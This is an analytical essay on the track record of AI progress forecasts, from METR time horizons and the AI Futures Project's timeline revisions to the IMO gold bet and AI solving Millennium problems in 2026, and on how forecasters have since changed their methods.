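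Todd blames two of his own mistakes. First, he treated percentages as if they rose in a straight line, when they follow an S-shaped curve. On that curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 18%. Second, he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he put many of his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one. That was a reasonable hedge, because progress could have slowed. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

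Other forecasters did not use the trend. Some explained their low Cybench forecasts by saying that the benchmark looked hard. Some also expected companies to hide high scores on a hacking test, which was reasonable given the companies' incentives but turned out to be wrong.

Habit may have made superforecasters' underestimates worse, because they earned their reputations mostly on questions about world politics, where assuming that little will change is usually right. Forecasting contests also tend to use benchmarks that developers have just begun to care about, and scores can rise quickly once several companies work on improving them. A forecaster who treats such a benchmark as representative of AI's abilities will guess too low on the scores but may still be right about the abilities.

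### The bet on Olympiad gold

In 2021 and early 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their views of AI progress would lead to different odds. Christiano expected AI to improve gradually on its way to transforming the economy, while Yudkowsky thought sudden leaps more likely. They chose the question of whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this a less than 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

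In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for gold. Christiano had given this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Taking Yudkowsky's figure as 16%, someone who had thought the two equally good judges of AI should now favour him by two to one. If AI had fallen short, the same calculation would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, because both had considered gold unlikely. Christiano's estimate was typical of the time. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave gold by 2025 an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

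The result is weaker evidence about sudden leaps. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system had scored 28, one point short of gold, though it took up to three days on some problems. Narrowly missing gold and then just reaching it a year later looks like the gradual progress Christiano expected, only faster. He had also put the chance of AI solving the contest's hardest problem by 2025 below 4%, and neither of that year's systems solved it.

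### METR's line after a year

The table extends the one-hour horizon of March 2025 using two doubling times: Kwa and colleagues' long-run figure of seven months, and a figure of about four months estimated from recent models. The last column gives METR's later estimates.

| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 1.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 2.0 hours |
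| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.2 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.0 hours | 6.7 hours | 12.0 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3.6 hours | 9.5 hours | 17.4 hours |

The seven-month line is below METR's confidence interval for all six models, and by April 2026 it was too low by a factor of almost five. The four-month line is also too low for all six, but it stays within the intervals or at their edge. Part of the gap arose because METR changed its tasks in January 2026, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. On the old tasks, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were still well above the seven-month line.

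Forecasts that extended the trend since 2024 did fairly well, but those that extended the trend since 2019 did badly. The data available in March 2025 could not show which trend to use, because the newer one covered only a year of models and a seven-month doubling time fitted the whole record. Blending the two rates did not fully solve the problem. Ajeya Cotra, who had come third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, did this in January 2026 and got a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. By April the measured estimate was already 17.4 hours. METR's original projection, that AI could automate many month-long software tasks within five years, runs until 2030.

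### The AI Futures Project's dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, became known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that, although the scenario was written before ChatGPT existed, it reads like a slightly garbled history of the years that followed. It correctly described chatbots and step-by-step reasoning, but it dated American limits on chip exports to China about two years too late and predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. Scott Alexander, who wrote that assessment, is not a neutral judge because he helped write the new scenario, AI 2027. But Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, similarly concludes that the technical forecasts held up and most of the political and cultural ones did not.

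*AI 2027*, which the team published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI agents speed up AI research until AI passes human level in mid-2027. The team considered this the most likely single course of events, but their median dates were later. The table tracks the medians of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
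| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The November change is larger than it looks because the milestones differ. An automated coder is AI so good that an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone because it could replace the company's human researchers too.

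The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why Kokotajlo shortened his timeline by eighteen months in early 2026. He reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four because new models had kept to the fast trend. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new rate, that threefold cut is about 1.6 doublings, or six months, so roughly a third of the revision came from lowering the target rather than from the trend.

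The team also grades its own scenario, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) put real progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, had found that the predictions for August 2025 came true by the end of September, about a month late. Those predictions were made less than half a year ahead, but the delay is consistent with the team's figure. The August 2026 update also lists misses. Americans did not become much more concerned about AI in the team's chosen poll, and China had not merged its AI projects.

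An average over many measures can hide the most important one. Early in 2026, the team put the overall pace at 65%, but Second Thoughts pointed out that the team's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The rest of the overall figure came largely from benchmark scores and data centre construction. A team member replied that company revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

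After METR reported on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from the report that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. The team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all mental work, a higher standard than AGI, will arrive before 2028.

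Events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen. METR also said it would not be surprised if the total acceleration were only 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the speed-up from AI would be 1.24-fold, in which case Kokotajlo's forecast was fine and the measurement was wrong. But others also underestimated the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report.

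### Learning or overreacting

Kokotajlo's dates moved later during 2025 and then about two years earlier during 2026. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also moved toward longer timelines, because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. It concluded that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that broke the trend. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks of years or even decades, as long as the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas.

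Reversals alone don't prove that a forecaster overreacted. A forecaster who uses evidence well should change their mind as new evidence arrives, but shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. If they expect to shorten their timeline next month, they should shorten it now. Their later revisions will therefore sometimes cancel earlier ones by chance.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out how much a forecaster's probabilities should move. If a forecaster starts with probability p, the squares of all their later changes should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the answer is known. For someone who starts at 50%, that total is 0.25. A swing of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so about six such swings would reach it. If their forecasts on many questions regularly swing more than that, they are reacting to noise. The AI Futures Project publishes its probability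 distributions, so anyone could run this test on them in a few years. Five sets of medians for changing milestones are too few to run it now.

Whether the November revision was too large depends mostly on how reliable METR's number is. Suppose a forecaster thought a fast world and a slow one equally likely. If METR would report such an acceleration 60% of the time in the fast world and 2% of the time in the slow one, the report should move the odds to 30 to 1 in favor of the fast world. If other causes could produce the same report 20% of the time in the slow world, the odds should move only to 3 to 1. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that, because of Anthropic's redactions, hardly any outsiders can tell how convincing the data are.

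In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks other causes of the acceleration are quite likely. He had largely endorsed METR's findings earlier in November but changed his mind within weeks. Outside estimates, including his own, had shown that AI could explain the whole acceleration if it made researchers seven times as fast. He now calculates that, with a speedup that large, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this means people work about 1.3 times as fast. He adds that METR measured AI's effect on AI research, which is not evidence that automated researchers would quickly produce AI that beats experts at everything else.

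Even Mowshowitz, who thought many of these revisions were overdue, writes on thezvi that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not. One partly hidden report seems to support that kind of estimate better than a firm date. The direction of the revisions is easier to defend, because METR's time horizons had already exceeded the slower trend by April.

### The theorems of autumn 2026

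AI's results in mathematics are a harder test, because people made dated forecasts about them and nobody can dispute whether a problem was open. In September 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. In October an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to many hard problems. In November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Claude then cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000.

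Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are Millennium Prize problems, two of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. People had solved only one of the seven. Forecasters had often been asked when AI would solve another:

| Forecast made | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 73 Metaculus users | 1% before July 2025 |
| December 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | Median about 2054 |
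| Early 2025 | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | Perhaps a year and a half away |
| 2025 | Expert panel | About 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| About November 2025 | 230 Metaculus users | 38% that AI solves the next one |
| June 2026 | 17 Metaculus users | Median December 2035 |

The first forecast, from clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, was right. The researchers' median, which Todd reports, was 28 years too late. The 38% comes from isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), which asked only who would solve the next problem. The last row comes from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. Those conditions add a few years to the forecast date, but not nine. Todd gave a 7% chance of an AI solution by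 the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

Strict rules can also make a wrong forecast score well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the expert panel's question counts a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication, so he gave 2% for 2027. AI had solved two of the problems by autumn 2026, but solutions from that autumn can't count before autumn 2028, so his 2% will probably still earn an excellent score. His 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, better reflected AI's progress in mathematics.

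### Did the benchmarks point to it?

Extending the trend in FrontierMath scores would have come close to predicting when models neared the top of the benchmark. The released o3 scored about 10% in April 2025, and the best model reached 40% by December. On an S-shaped curve, going from 10% to 40% takes as much improvement as going from 40% to 80%. At the same pace, the score would have reached about 80% in August 2026, and it was 94% in September.

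But someone still had to judge what 94% would mean for problems with no known answer. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems that were already solved and having new insights. When asked whether mathematical benchmarks were a useful guide, Mayland said he did not know. They had no trend to extrapolate, because AI had never solved a problem of this kind.

METR's trend at least measures task length, which can be extended to a Millennium problem. Some mathematicians have spent most of an 80,000-hour career on one. Starting from one hour in March 2025, it takes 16.3 doublings to reach 80,000 hours. The trend would get there in August 2030 if each doubling takes four months, or in September 2034 if each takes seven. Both dates are late, but far closer than 2054.

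The forecasts put breakthroughs too late partly because a developer who tries many famous problems needs only one success, not a 50% success rate. METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview, which has a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, implies about a 1 in 900 chance of success on an 80,000-hour task. That estimate is unreliable because it extends the curve from hours to a working lifetime, but it shows why the first breakthrough can come years before AI can reliably complete tasks of that length.

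The best forecast in the table was a guess by an insider, Hassabis, whose year and a half pointed to the middle of 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a similar prediction in July 2025, which Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Executives make many such predictions and have products to sell, and Todd finds that advances they expect within six months have tended to take six to 18 months. Mayland's 2030 forecast was so much higher than the panel's because he had taken Hassabis's remark seriously.

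### What has not come due

If AI reached a milestone in 2026 that had been forecast for 2054, the forecast would be proved wrong 28 years early, but a forecast that is 28 years too optimistic can't be proved wrong until its date has passed. Forecasts for milestones that AI has already reached will therefore always include many that were too slow. Forecasters also underestimated progress in the contests with fixed dates, which avoid this problem, so the pattern of underestimates since 2021 is probably real for benchmarks.

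The people whose technical forecasts have scored best could still be wrong about when AI will be able to do most economically valuable mental work. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Naam compared the *AI 2027* scenario with real tasks inside OpenAI and found it far too optimistic.

The AGI forecasts that have come due all predicted AGI too early. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Forecasts like his show that confident judgement can be badly wrong, but they don't show whether today's trends lead to AGI, because they weren't based on measured trends.

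Accuracy on short-term questions also doesn't yet show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy had no clear relationship with how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. The expert panel's median date for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and the superforecasters' is 2047. Their definition is stricter than most, requiring AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every desk job. Yet the AI Futures Project's date for an even stricter milestone is two decades earlier.

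Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. Otherwise, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 99 to 91.

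## How forecasters have changed their methods

Most forecasters accept that extrapolating a single trend in past scores can't reveal a paradigm shift in advance, and many no longer rely on that method. Some now compare several curves. Others model the causes of progress, estimate how hard the remaining tasks are, or decide beforehand what evidence should make them revise a forecast. A simple test of each change is whether it would have helped in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first reasoning model.

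### Comparing several curves

A forecaster who fits only one curve assumes in advance how progress will continue. Epoch AI instead ranked eight curves by how well they predicted later models, and the best one used a separate line for reasoning models. Forecasters could not have fitted that line in August 2024 because it had no data points yet. Comparing curves can help forecasters notice a breakthrough within months of it happening, but not predict it.

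Even afterwards, the data may fit very different futures. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2, and all four fit about equally well. The table shows when three of the curves reach 50% time horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals. These seem to be calendar months and years, so a month is about 730 hours rather than the 167 working hours in a month.

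| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Quadratic, with ever faster doublings | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Power law, which can bend either way | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |

The fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches one month. So the same measurements are consistent with a one-month horizon in late 2027, in late 2028 or never.

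Technical choices in the fitting also affect the measured trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in a penalty on steep curves that made every model's curve slightly too shallow. This tended to raise the strongest models' 50% horizons and lower the weakest models', so the trend looked a little steeper than it was.

The choice between tasks of average difficulty and tasks picked at random matters more for 80% horizons. METR originally estimated about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reanalysis gives 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than one minute for tasks picked at random, because some tasks of the same length are far harder than others. If the doubling time is constant, this choice alone moves the forecast date for a one-month 80% horizon from February 2029 to October 2030. A statistician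 who works with METR replied that his own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models.

Forecasters who report the whole range of dates are less likely to be overconfident. But their curves are all smooth, and none includes a breakthrough that has not happened yet.

### Modelling the causes of progress

The AI Futures Project tries to model why time horizons lengthen. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a company's computing power and research determine how fast its software improves, and computing power and software together make up its effective compute. As effective compute grows, time horizons lengthen until they reach the level the forecaster chose for an automated coder. Once all coding is automated, researchers can run experiments faster, which improves the software and raises effective compute further.

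The model also includes research taste, the judgement to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results. AI's taste also improves with effective compute, and once it matches the best human researcher's, AI can do all the research. The pace of progress then depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the team's median settings, taste improves more slowly. If only taste improved, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the last.

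A forecaster can use such a model to work out how a chip shortage would change the forecast date, which a line on a chart can't show. Writing the assumptions down also makes mistakes easier to find. The team's earlier model didn't account for software improvements getting harder to find, and it contained a bug. Correcting these and other problems moved the forecast date for full automation of coding three to five years later. The team says these corrections changed its forecast more than new evidence about AI had.

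The results still depend heavily on one number, which sets how much growth in effective compute each doubling of the time horizon needs compared with the previous doubling. The horizon eventually becomes infinite if this number is below 1, but not if it is 1. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing the number from 0.92 to 1 in the default settings moves the forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. METR (2026) notes that there is little data for choosing this number.

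METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the larger rival model. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. The model can reach that level without fully automated coding or superhuman research taste, so the case for rapid automation doesn't depend on the larger model's structure. But it starts from current rates of algorithmic progress, which could change if research needed a new paradigm.

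### Evidence from workers and customers

By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone to forecast when the automated coder would arrive, because nobody knew how long a horizon it would need. Kokotajlo had asked whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Going from one month to 100 years takes 10.2 doublings, which adds almost three and a half years to the forecast even if each doubling takes only four months.

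In August 2026 the team added two other ways to estimate the date. The one it trusts most uses the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers. If they work U times as fast with AI as without it, the simple version assumes that U − 1 grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((U needed − 1) ÷ (U now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were already twice as fast and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. He also estimated that the speed-up multiple minus one doubled every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 at that rate takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. Raising the target to a 32-fold speed-up adds only three or four months.

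The present speed-up is harder to estimate. A METR study found that developers were 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up in April. Starting from 1.2 would move Kokotajlo's estimated date for the automated coder about a year later, and starting from 4 would move it eight months earlier.

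The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a forecaster can guess how much the leading company would earn once it had an automated coder, then estimate the matching index score and the date. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers instead of doing research.

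Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, speed-up and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he guessed the inputs for all three, and the team admits that it may have been unconsciously biased toward its existing views. Speed-up and revenue help address the objection that benchmarks are a poor measure of real work, but they can't be used to foresee a paradigm shift, since neither would rise until people were using the new method.

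Understanding the causes of a trend has not always led to better forecasts. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought the faster progress since 2024 had probably come from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning. He expected the pace to fall back once reinforcement learning used most of the computing power for training. Instead, METR's next estimates rose above even the faster trend.

He also replied directly to the charge about missing breakthroughs. He thought present AI might lack two important abilities, learning continually and learning from little data, but might be able to automate AI research without either. Automated researchers would then soon find whatever was missing. If he is right, forecasters need to foresee only the automation of research, for which they have trends to extend. So far, however, AI agents have been much better at refining training methods than at inventing them.

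### An illustration with three rates

Kokotajlo also wondered whether to treat new paradigms as a yearly chance that the slope of the trend changes. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show what a possible change of slope does to a forecast. A target is 30 points away on some index, and the trend rises by 15 points a year. The forecaster thinks this rate will probably continue but allows for a change that begins at once:

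| Rate | Probability | Time to target |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points a year | 30% | 1 year |
| 15 points a year | 50% | 2 years |
| 7.5 points a year | 20% | 4 years |

Allowing for breakthroughs, the chance of reaching the target is 30% after one year and 80% after two. The median is still two years, the same as the trend alone gives, but the possible dates now run from one year to four. Looking only at the median would miss the rise from zero to 30% in the chance of reaching the target within a year.

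The rate could realistically double, since Epoch AI's index rose 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared and 14 a year afterwards. The median would move to one year only if the forecaster gave a doubling more than a 50% chance. If the forecaster considered many possible rates instead of three, the median would move slightly earlier whenever speed-ups were more likely than slowdowns. The range would be narrower if the rate changed later. For example, the target would be 18 months away if the rate doubled after the first year, and three years away if it halved then.

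Progress eventually reaches the target at all three rates. If the 20% is instead the chance that progress stops short of the target until somebody has a new idea, the median is still two years, but a fifth of the forecast has no date.

### Starting from the difficulty of the task

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, proposed a way to estimate when such an idea might come. He thinks trends are often the better guide to tasks that AI can already partly do, but a poor guide to tasks it can't do at all. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. It did not include answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the abilities in the table would have missed all of them.

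For tasks like these, Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves that the task is possible. He argues that four things should be enough to match it:

- computing power of about 10¹⁵ operations a second to run the system
- about 10²⁴ operations to train it, roughly what a brain performs in 30 years
- as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime
- a learning algorithm smaller than 100 megabytes, a limit he takes from the size of the human genome, that a search could find with fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations, his upper limit for evolution

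He judged that developers already had the first three for most tasks and lacked only the algorithm. To estimate when they might find it, he assumed that the computing power needed for the search was equally likely to be any power of ten between what people had already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵. He expected the total used to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of those 15 powers of ten:

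chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 = 3 ÷ (45 − 30) = 20%

He halved this to 10% because the model might be wrong. He then said the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

Of the four responses, this one deals most directly with a missing idea, because it gives the idea a probability without saying what it is. A forecaster using it in August 2024 would not have foreseen reasoning models, but it would have kept them from treating AI's abilities at the time as a limit. The 20% depends little on the starting point. If people had used as few as 10²⁶ operations, which Erdil thought possible, the probability would be 16%.

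The assumption that all powers of ten are equally likely matters much more. As with Laplace's rule, which counts years of failure, the odds depend mostly on how forecasters choose to represent ignorance. Developers have also used most of their computing power to train and run models, not to search for new learning algorithms. Sarma and colleagues add that estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude.

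Erdil also uses his approach to predict which tasks AI will master first. He expected AI to match people in scientific reasoning sooner than in sight and movement, because evolution has had much less time to improve scientific reasoning. An influential 2023 study, by contrast, had found less scope for language models in science. The theorems of autumn 2026 fit Erdil's prediction, though AI's success there may also reflect how unusually easy mathematics is to check.

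### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners worry less about the exact date of AGI and agree beforehand on which events would make them reassess their plans. Two of their examples are an AI system completing weeks-long software projects by itself and AI automating more than 50% of AI research. Either should make planners reconsider any strategy that assumes AGI is far away. The second may not be distant, since Claude was already completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks by August 2026.

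Some forecasters warn against "trip wires", milestones that set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People disagreed about what each one meant, and the right response depended on circumstances that nobody could have specified in advance.

They also think different policies should depend on different evidence. Security measures should start as soon as AI demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if the model is not on sale. Help for displaced workers can start once effects on jobs have been measured, but governments need to prepare the programmes years earlier.

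Forecasters who use triggers no longer have to foresee a paradigm shift, but they must still notice it in time. Suppose scores in the illustration normally vary by about five points around the trend, as they do on Epoch's index. If the rate doubles, scores will be five points above the old line after four months, and the target will then be eight months away. Eight months may be enough to prepare new safety tests, but it is little time to pass a law. A trigger of this kind would have gone off in December 2024, when the full version of o1 scored clearly above the older trend.

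Forecasters could have more warning of a new AI method if it were hard to scale up. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers might have to adapt the method to computer systems designed for the old one, which takes extra work and investment. But a trigger based on language models' scores would not detect a different kind of AI until someone tested it.

Triggers also require measures that keep working. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR might give up measuring time horizons by 2027, because the cost of longer tasks grows exponentially. If it did, nobody could tell whether horizons were still growing steadily or accelerating. METR has since added longer tasks, but Genewein and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to measure general intelligence beyond human level with a finite test.

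### How good the records are

All these methods depend on past measurements, and *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines whether the public ones can be combined. The audit covers 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a 50% time horizon from METR. Most of the closed systems, including all those from 2026, have no compute estimate, and none of the 35 systems with openly available weights has a METR horizon. These gaps are a particular problem for models of the causes of progress, which need estimates of how much capability a given amount of computing power produces.

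Costa also compared the time horizons of seven models on METR's old tasks and on the January 2026 collection that replaced them. Each doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A seven-month doubling time on the old tasks would therefore become 5.8 months on the new ones, with a range of 5.0 to 6.9, without any change in the models. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in the number of doublings would take about 31 models measured on both versions.

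Of the 71 numerical results in the audit, 52 come from METR. They share the same tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect all 52. METR's share is partly a result of Costa choosing systems for a study of compute and capability. Epoch's index draws on dozens of benchmarks, but even a broad index can't supply missing compute figures. Costa warns that "the most precise part of many frontier-AI forecasts may be the date", but he does not conclude that forecasting is impossible. He wants forecasters to state which version of a test they used and how they linked it to earlier ones.

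One remedy he lists is to run the same group of open models on every new test. Their training compute is usually known, so this would fill both gaps. The results would be less informative about the strongest models, which are not open and often not released.

Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, as METR saw at Anthropic. If a company's models improve by 14 points a year and it releases each one after six months of internal use, the public record is always seven points behind. If the delay grows, the public trend will also rise more slowly than actual progress. A company could also use a new paradigm for months before outsiders saw it as a sudden jump. Sarma and colleagues want companies to track how much of their research is done by AI, in a standard format that they could later share with regulators. They acknowledge that competition makes companies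 reluctant to do this unless others do too.

### The missing probability

Better records would help forecasters notice a paradigm shift sooner, but would not show whether AGI requires one. Forecasters can now include the possibility that it does, but they still have to choose the probability themselves. Erdil calculates it by giving every power of ten equal weight, and the illustration assumes 20%.

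The trend in AI progress has changed too few times for a reliable estimate of how often it changes. Epoch's index shows one clear change of rate in the three and a half years after GPT-4. If such changes happen at random, a standard 95% interval for their frequency runs from about once every 140 years to about three times every two years. Even a precise estimate would cover only breakthroughs that move the index, and the breakthrough AGI needs, if it needs one, might not move it.
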